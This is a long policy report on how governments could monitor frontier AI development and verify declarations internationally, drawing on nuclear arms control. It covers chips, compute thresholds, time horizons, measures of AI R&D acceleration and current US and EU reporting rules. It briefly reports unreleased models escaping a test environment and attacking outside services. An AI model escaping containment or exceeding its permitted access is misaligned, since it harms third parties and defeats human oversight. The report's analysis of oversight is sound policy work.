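# National monitoring of advanced AI and its international review: what arms control teaches about verification

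## What is a national AI monitoring system, and what would an international review add?

A national AI monitoring system is the set of laws, offices and tools a government uses to learn how the most capable AI models on its territory are developed. Its staff would want to know how many specialised chips the country holds and who runs them, which large computations are producing new models, what those models can do, what has gone wrong with them, and how much AI development is done by AI itself. A government can run such a system for its own purposes without sharing the results. In an international review, several governments send their findings, in a common form, to a body that no single government controls, and its staff compare the reports and judge whether to believe them.

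### Compute, and why monitors start with chips

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its developer uses computers to adjust the function's internal numbers repeatedly until the output fits a vast body of examples or scores well on practice tasks. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model in this way. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. Both use compute, the computing work that chips do, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

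Frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that build the most capable models, need a great deal of compute. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, the compute used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. No single chip comes close to supplying enough, so developers link thousands of processors, built to multiply big tables of numbers in parallel, and run them together for weeks or months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines "large-scale" use as thousands of chips for multiple months. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total speed.

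This dependence on hardware makes monitoring conceivable. Chips sit in buildings, draw electricity and can be counted, whereas data and code are easily copied and sent over networks. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The board acknowledges that compute is partly a substitute for a better measure, because present techniques for examining a model's inner workings are too weak to prove much about them to an outsider. Baker and colleagues caution that inspectors might establish that a run stayed below a set number of operations without knowing whether that limit was the right one for safety.

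### Monitoring and verification, correctness and completeness

Monitoring is the gathering of data, and verification is the use of that data to judge whether a state is keeping an agreement and whether its declarations, the formal reports of what it has and does under the agreement, are true. For example, metering a data centre's power supply is monitoring, and judging whether the reading fits the declared number of chips is verification. The distinction is an old one in arms control, and *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, makes it in much the same way. The handbook lists three uses of verification, which are catching violations, discouraging them, and letting honest states show that they are complying. UNIDIR also warns that, in rare cases, a violator may use the inspection system to claim a "clean bill of health".

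Nuclear inspectors check a declaration for correctness, meaning that what it states is true, and for completeness, meaning that it leaves nothing out. If a government declares 40 data centres, inspectors test correctness by visiting and counting those 40. To test completeness, they have to satisfy themselves that there are no others, without being told where to look. Baker and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI verification, where reviewers must check that the declared uses of compute follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether on known machines or in hidden data centres.

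Failures of completeness have been more damaging in the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the same lead author, describes how the nuclear inspection system, especially before the 1990s, concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspectors were visiting the country.

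### From developer to secretariat

Information about a training run would reach an international body through several organizations. Under an arrangement that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the compute, such as a cloud company that rents chips to the developer, checks that notice before granting access. The national authority, the government body that collects data at home and sends declarations abroad, includes the notices in the country's declaration. The international secretariat, the staff of the treaty body, then receives, compares and checks the declarations of all members.

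Reporting can fail at each of these steps. A developer may miscount by accident, because a model often emerges from several runs and some abandoned attempts, and it is not obvious which of these to count. It may also cheat by splitting one run into two that each fall below the reporting threshold. The cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, but it may know little about what its customer computed, and it has no commercial reason to question a good customer. If the developer owns its data centres, there is no cloud company to check its report against.

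The most common fault of a national authority may be weakness. A panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007) noted that some states have serious problems monitoring private actors within their territory. But an authority also has motives to misreport that companies lack, such as keeping a military project out of its report or protecting a favoured national company. The secretariat can misread an honest report, withhold an awkward finding because a powerful member objects, or leak what members told it.

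A national authority inspects its own country's companies, but it also represents that country when it comes under international inspection. Even if the authority does its work well, it cannot by itself dispel the suspicion that the government is covering for itself. An international review would add an outside check, which no national system can supply. But if the review's secretariat sees only what national authorities forward, it will repeat every mistake in the original notices.

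### Existing treaty bodies

Four arrangements for weapons serve as the usual models.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states which have renounced nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. These states declare how much material they have and where it is. Baker describes how inspectors measure the material on site, confirm the layout of facilities and keep them under surveillance. For secret sites, the agency relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services.

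The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans an entire class of weapon. Its inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many industrial chemicals could be used to make weapons. A member state can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. In a foreword to the United Nations report, the Secretary-General called the convention's verification arrangements the most far-reaching of any disarmament agreement.

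The nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO) monitors mostly from a distance. Its network of about 300 sensor stations detects the waves and airborne particles a nuclear explosion produces, and analysts infer where they came from. The organisation cannot carry out the on-site inspections its treaty provides for because the treaty has never entered into force.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Hunger (2016), a specialist in biological arms control, found the elements of a verification system only in draft form: voluntary exchanges of information, an investigation mechanism under the UN Secretary-General, and a consultation procedure.

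Baker reviewed the nuclear record and found no known major failure in the strongest system of each type, although weaker predecessors did fail. An undiscovered violation would not appear in that record. He also found that each strong system grew out of a weaker one, which is some encouragement for anyone who would start with an imperfect AI register.

These bodies do different jobs. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026), by two analysts from nuclear policy, criticises writers on AI for moving freely between two kinds of verification that differ in theme and in practice. The IAEA works within a state. Its inspectors check whether a civilian energy programme really is civilian, and try to detect in good time any diversion of enough material to matter for a weapon. Arms control operates between states, which agree on a limit, on missiles for instance, and on a protocol for checking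 it. Each party then decides whether the other's observed behaviour complies with the agreement. The checking can be extremely intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the test-ban sensors.

An international review of frontier AI would share features with both IAEA safeguards and arms control. Like the IAEA, it would inspect commercial facilities with mostly peaceful uses, but its parties would be rivals, as in arms control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, but an AI review that exempted the strongest states would miss most of the activity it was set up to monitor. Panda and McKeon argue that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification were political rather than technical, and they expect the same for AI.

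### The calls of 2026

For some years this was a subject for specialists. It became urgent in 2026 because developers began to warn that AI was taking over the work of improving AI. In early June Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, published a report on its own progress towards automating that work, which the Council on Foreign Relations discussed in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and political means to coordinate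 a slowdown.

By August there were more than 1,300 signatories, according to the think tank IFP, which assessed the argument claim by claim. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI R&D (AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems). It thought the claim that this would bring serious risks was plausible, but that the risks were hard to measure. It also called "pacing" vague and proposed a definition. Governments would specify which automated research activities are dangerous and beyond what threshold, and would encourage companies that cross it to shift people and chips towards safety work or towards spreading existing AI more widely. Under such a rule, monitors would have to know how a company uses its chips as well as how many it has.

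In September Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation. The second was that in July a group of unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable group, just as poorly aligned with its developers' intentions, could do catastrophic damage.

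His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing this at once. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. He also writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the United States' lead in AI. Officials in Beijing have an obvious reason to read that passage carefully, and it is part of the reason the last step cannot rest on goodwill.

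### A reference case, and State A

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a deliberately demanding example of an agreement between the United States and China. Each country must declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute on the chips covered by the agreement, and no such run may go ahead undeclared or unmonitored. National law requires laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly governed secretariat receives narrowly specified reports of chip use and compares them with chip inventories and other evidence. It can also request managed access, an inspection in which the host may protect secrets but must still answer the inspectors' question. The two countries agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

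The agreement does not limit AI development, but it gives each side warning of the other's advances. Daley argues that the value of this warning depends on what each government expects a lead to bring. If both expect a small lead to be temporary, each may prefer fewer surprises. A government that believes a large lead would last and decide the contest has no incentive to take part, because warning would only weaken its advantage. Daley also acknowledges that the two-country form is a simplification, since a working regime would need other states that host chips and cloud services. His broader thesis is that verification problems in AI make one another worse.

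How much checking to do is a political choice as well as a technical one. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

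A hypothetical country, State A, has joined an agreement of this kind. It declares 3 million H100-equivalents at 40 sites and must declare every training run above 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million days on one chip.

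State A's average site, with 75,000 chips, would therefore reach the threshold in about 39 days. The whole national stock would reach it in just under a day if it could all be used for one task. A reviewer would be more troubled that 30,000 chips, 1 per cent of the declared total, could reach it in a little over three months. Most industries would accept a 1 per cent error in an inventory, but in State A's it could hide a run that the agreement exists to reveal.

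### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Much of this reasoning draws on nuclear history, and several people who know that history well object to applying it to AI. Panda and Christopher LaRoche argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that the nuclear world has nothing comparable to the public release of a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Gibbons (2026) quotes this line in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and adds that the harm from AI occurs when people use released models maliciously. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a similar objection on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose technology. In a later conversation, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) contended that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task, and should come before international frameworks.

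Daley concedes much of the criticism, calling the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. An AI race that might end in one side's lasting monopoly may not provide that basis. The method that carries over is to ask what inspectors can observe, what else they learn in the process, and how much uncertainty a government will tolerate. Panda and McKeon, who criticize the analogy, also name verification as one of the areas where it gives useful guidance.

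That seems the right place to draw the line, though even the methods need adjusting. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Chips give off no such signature, and the same chip can train a model and serve customers on the same day. Public release is even harder to monitor this way. Once a developer has published the file of numbers that makes up a model, anyone can copy it and run it on a modest set of machines, and an exact count of the chips at State A's 40 sites would not show where the copies went.

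## What should a national system measure?

A count of State A's chips would show a reviewer how much AI development the country could carry out, but not what its developers had made. A national authority would need to measure at least seven quantities to follow frontier AI from the hardware to its effects. The last concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The reporting times below are suggestions, some borrowed from American proposals of 2026.

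| Quantity | Unit | Who holds the data | When to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by type, place and owner | Physical chips and H100-equivalents | Data-centre operators, cloud companies, chip sellers | Quarterly, and when a large batch moves |
| Large training runs | Operations (FLOP) | Developer; the cloud company knows the chip-hours | Before the start and at the end |
| Capability evaluation results | Score on a named test under stated conditions | Developer, outside testers | For each new model |
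| Automated AI R&D | Share of research compute that AI agents use on their own; speed-up of progress | Developer | Quarterly, and within days of a sharp change |
| Models in internal use before release | Number of models and weeks of use | Developer | At first use |
| Serious incidents | Reports, graded by severity | Developer, sometimes the victim | Within 72 hours |
| Protection of model weights | Copies, people with access, strongest attacker withstood in a test | Developer, cloud company | Yearly; thefts at once |

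### Chips and training runs

Even an accurate chip count can mislead, because the H100-equivalent adds up the chips' speed and ignores the links between them. A hall with 75,000 tightly linked chips can train one very large model. The same number scattered over fifty towns would do so slowly, though they could answer customers' questions well. The conversion also depends on numerical precision, because a newer chip's advantage over an H100 varies with the number format. A declaration should therefore list the number of physical chips of each type beside the converted total. A data centre may also go unreported if one company owns it, another runs it and a third rents every chip in it, because each may assume that the others have reported.

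An authority can estimate the size of a training run from the hardware or from the model. The hardware estimate, already used for State A's sites, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran and the speed they achieved. For the usual kind of language model, the rule of thumb for the model estimate is six operations per weight in use for each token (fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 33 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 10^26 operations. The cloud company can supply the first estimate and the developer the second, so the authority should ask about a large gap between them. A modest gap proves little, since a developer that gets 50 per cent of its chips' rated speed performs two-thirds more operations in the same chip-hours than one that gets 30 per cent.

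### Compute thresholds and what wears them down

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. California's law sets its threshold at 10^26. At the speed assumed earlier, State A's average site would cross the European threshold in about four days and the Californian one in 39.

A compute threshold is attractive because a developer knows its compute budget before training starts, when there is no model to test. It also spares small companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, uses a threshold of 10^26 in its August 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, and notes that only the largest training runs today reach it. ARI adds a second condition, at least $100 million spent on training in the past year, which limits its scheme to a handful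 of developers.

Large runs are broadly few and visible at present, but they are few by choice. State A's chips could complete about 94 runs of 10^26 operations every quarter if they did nothing else. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect large runs to stay in a few big data centres as long as nobody restricts them. Under a ban, they expect a cheating state to spread a run over many smaller sites, perhaps of 5,000 chips each. One such site would need 19 months to reach 10^26 operations, and twenty together would need about a month if communication between them caused no delay. Large runs may therefore be least visible when a state is violating a ban, which is the case a treaty needs to detect.

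Another weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that models below it can become more capable. ARI warns that as algorithms become more efficient, models trained with less compute may eventually match today's best. If, for illustration, the training compute needed for a given level of capability fell threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. If the requirement fell more than tenfold a year, an equally capable model would fall below even the European threshold of 10^25 within a year.

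Reinforcement learning makes it harder to count the operations used in training. A model attempts many tasks, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, which is inference, and a developer can spread that work over loosely connected sites. A rule that excludes these operations will miss a large part of how current models improve. Even if the rule includes them, a regulator would struggle to infer a model's ability from the number of operations because, as IFP points out, outsiders still understand poorly how the scale of this kind of training affects what a model can do.

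An operator can get better results from a finished model without any new training run to report, by giving it more computing time per question or by running many copies and keeping the best answer. A developer can also train a small model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. That training run may be tiny because the stronger model's developer has already done the hard part.

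The compute threshold is still useful for deciding who must report, but it should not be used to judge who is dangerous. ARI calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed cycle, then move to a definition based on capability. Lowering the threshold each year would keep old capabilities covered, but it would also cover more and more ordinary work. It would be better to also require developers to declare any model that matches the test results of an already declared one, however little compute it took.

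### What a model can do

That rule would emphasize capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially what it could do that is dangerous. A score means little without the test conditions, since the same model may do far better with software tools, more attempts or more time. Scores also stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and results from laboratories in two different countries are even harder to compare.

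METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, set out a measure that is easier to interpret in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, gave models the same tasks and recorded how often the models succeeded. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long such people take to finish tasks that the model completes half the time.

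*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the series with harder tasks, most of them in software, and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best public model managed about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow about 1.8 times in a quarter and tenfold in a year. The main argument for quarterly declarations is that a yearly one would be far out of date by the time the next arrived.

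A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, so it may not do a day's work reliably. The horizon is also a poor measure of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding which experiment is worth running is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program, so an authority that tracked only the horizon could overestimate how near a company was to automating its research.

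### How much AI speeds up its own development

Governments now want to measure the degree of automation more than any other quantity, but its unit is the least settled. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, its term for AI development that AI itself accelerates. Companies have since published several candidate measures.

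The weakest measures count effort. In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI objected in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) that this figure measures running time, not discoveries or better models. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a full workday to the total.

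Completed work is a better guide. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, estimated that in October agents completed without help 46 per cent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Results varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the jobs that involved writing inference code. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate can fall while agents improve if researchers give them more ambitious work. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably be slower than such figures suggest, because research has many bottlenecks.

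Staff surveys can be weak evidence, even if they look like an easy alternative. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that the danger from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey was poor evidence for it, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was likely to skew replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

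The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Its main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR divided the index's growth rate since October 2025 by its earlier rate and got 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

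Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the rate has doubled, this guess implies that without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

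The 1.9 figure is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers in the sample lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The evidence seems to support the direction of change well, but not the exact multiple. An authority that receives such a figure should also require the range.

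A national system should also require data on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The newer internal models make that argument untenable. In August, IFP still reported that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

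Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Midway through the review, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Outside readers have to trust METR's conclusion because they can see only part of the reasoning. A foreign government reading a national declaration would often be in the same position, without METR's reputation to rely on.

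The episode also shows how a defensible statement can mislead. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

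The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded only that the July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, and that the catastrophic risk from them was low. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. A reporting rule based on a single number invites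 this kind of argument, so a national system would do better to collect the estimate, its range and the underlying data.

### Confidential filings or publication?

ARI proposes that the US government collect such data by law. Each covered developer would file a confidential report every quarter on the automation of its research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. This follows the way publicly traded American companies already report. Each filing would center on figures an auditor can check against records, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work in each category of research and the share of AI output that a person examined. Developers' own estimates, such as how many researcher-hours the AI replaced, would only supplement these figures. ARI would punish knowingly false statements and missing records, but never truthful disclosures.

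IFP wants companies to publish this information voluntarily and opposes a legal mandate for most of it. The information includes the compute spent on AI-designed versus human-designed experiments, and the gap in ability between internal and public models. Legal duties would cover incident reports, whistleblower protection, how companies manage the risks of automated research, and the documents that describe how a model should behave. IFP thinks the commercial and geopolitical sensitivity is manageable, partly because the leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the general technical facts.

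Under IFP's scheme, any foreign government could read the published data without a treaty, but each company would decide what to leave out, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies would remove the most informative figures first. ARI's filings would be uniform and complete enough to compare from quarter to quarter, but the government would keep them confidential, so an international review could not use them. ARI's scheme is still the better basis for a national system, because the government would collect data that companies could otherwise withhold, and could later agree to share a summary of it. The scheme would need a strict definition of "autonomous", or companies could reduce the share they report as autonomous by having an employee click "approve".

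### Internal models, incidents and stolen weights

ARI counts internal use as deployment, because a model can reach dangerous capabilities while only its developer has access to it. But it is hard to decide what counts as one model. Developers save many versions during training and adapt them for different jobs, so a company could report two internal models or forty without lying. The first use of a version for real work, rather than testing, is a more natural event to report. Outsiders who test a model only after its release may still underestimate what it did in-house. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute with their own models as ordinary users have.

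Incident counts can also mislead, because a company that watches its systems closely will report more incidents than one that does not. Reports should therefore state how much AI activity the company monitored. The wording of a reporting rule also affects which incidents are disclosed. IFP found that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-out from its test environment. In its own June blueprint, OpenAI asks companies to report critical incidents "involving deployed models", which might not have covered the break-out either, since the models were unreleased. The 72-hour deadline in the table comes from the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, which would cover incidents from internal use.

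There is no agreed scale for how well model weights are protected, and IFP is still asking American agencies to establish common guidelines. A national system can start by counting the copies and the people who can access them, but a more informative measure is the strongest kind of attacker, from a lone amateur to a state intelligence service, that the defences have withstood in a realistic test. A record of no thefts is much weaker evidence, because a competent thief leaves the original in place and the theft may go unnoticed. Weight protection belongs in a national report because every other entry depends on it. A stolen copy can run on chips listed in someone else's declaration or on undeclared chips.

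### A sample declaration

State A's form for one quarter might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Entry | State A declares | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.4 million physical chips of four types, equal to 3 million H100s, at 40 sites with 11 owners | Largely. Inspectors can count at the 40 sites but cannot exclude a 41st |
| Training runs above 10^26 operations | Three: 6 × 10^26, 3 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^26 | Partly. Chip-hours and electricity limit what was possible |
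| Evaluations | Best released model has a 24-hour time horizon; above the national warning level for cyber-attack, below it for biology | Yes, by repeating the tests |
| Automated AI R&D | Agents used 18% of research compute on their own; staff reviewed 6% of the output | Only with company records |
| Speed-up of progress | 1.6 times, range 1.2 to 2.5 | No. It rests on internal data and judgement |
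| Internal models | Two, in use for 5 and 12 weeks | No, without someone inside the company |
| Serious incidents | Four, including one escape from a test environment | Only where an outside victim noticed |
| Model weights | Six frontier models, copies at nine sites, 1,900 people with access; defences withstood a test attack at the level of a criminal group; no known theft | Partly. Testers can repeat the attack but cannot confirm that no theft occurred |

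At the speed assumed for State A, 3 million H100-equivalents could perform about 9.4 × 10^27 operations in a quarter. The three declared runs total 1.05 × 10^27, or 11 per cent of that. Answering customers' questions, experiments and smaller training runs may well account for the other 89 per cent, but the form has no line for them. The same compute would be enough for more than 80 further runs at the threshold.

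## What do governments already collect?

No government could fill in State A's form today. The United States, the European Union, Britain and China each collect some of the information it requires, but they do so to look for national-security dangers, supervise a market, keep chips from a rival or control what chatbots tell the public. As of December 2026, the United States, home to most of the leading developers, relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. American companies are legally required to give more of this information to the European Union than to their own government.

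### Voluntary testing in Washington

The federal government gets most of its test results through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. CAISI's staff test models before and after release, and developers may give them versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing a model trained to refuse dangerous questions shows little about whether it could answer them. Because officials run the tests, they don't have to rely on the developer's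 account of the results. But no statute requires companies to take part, and the agreements cover finished or nearly finished models, not chips or training runs.

CAISI has also lost some of its standing. In May it had a newly appointed director, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that staff at the centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, now report informally to a White House office. A foreign government would have reason to discount a favourable test of an American model if the testers answer to the president's staff.

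The second federal source is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. It directs a group led by the National Security Agency, the country's signals-intelligence service, to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised the framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it was still unpublished in September. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies know the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the list of covered models and the thresholds are also secret.

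De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable, but sees no need for this much secrecy. She points out that export-control rules have long included public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She wants the government to publish at least yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the outcomes were. An international secretariat would want the same figures but could not currently get them. De Mooy also questions how voluntary the scheme is, noting that the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days while officials were still drafting the scheme.

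The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, contains company promises but gives governments no new data. Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The reports all go to the board committee, and the accord creates no new regulatory duty. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also spoke of naming about ten people to watch over the enterprise, and notes that the text leaves room for later legislation.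 If the companies keep their promises, there will be audit reports that a national authority could one day demand.

### American duties to report

State laws impose most of the compulsory reporting in the United States. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It places heavier duties on large developers, which are those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority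 within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The quarterly summary is the closest equivalent in American law to State A's row on internal models. But it covers risks, so a developer could write one without stating how many internal models it uses or when it began using them. The Office of Emergency Services has no inspectors to check the summary. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a report is missing or false.

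From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules, notes that both laws put duties only on developers. A cloud company therefore doesn't have to report anything, and the state cannot check the developer's account against the cloud company's record of chip-hours. Legislators also dropped mandatory outside evaluation from both laws before passing them, so developers need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois's recently approved SB 315 does require third-party evaluation.

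For a little over a year, the federal government had something closer to a declaration. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, the results of safety tests and how they protected model weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which is still in force, so a president could restore this reporting without Congress.

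The US government's records on chips come from export controls. A company that needs a licence to ship advanced chips abroad must tell the Commerce Department which chips it is sending, how many and to whom, and officials later visit some of the buyers. These records are detailed, but they cover only chips that leave the country. An American cloud company needs no export licence for chips it buys for a data centre in Texas, so the records are least complete for the United States, which has the most chips.

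Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three larger schemes that Congress is considering: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would do the most for monitoring because it would place government evaluators inside companies, where they could see models that nobody has submitted for approval.

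### The European Union

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations, or once it knows the model will. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including training compute, training time and energy use, and give it to the Commission on request. For models above the threshold, the developer must evaluate dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Companies may sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code sets reporting deadlines by severity, with two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious security breach, including stolen weights.

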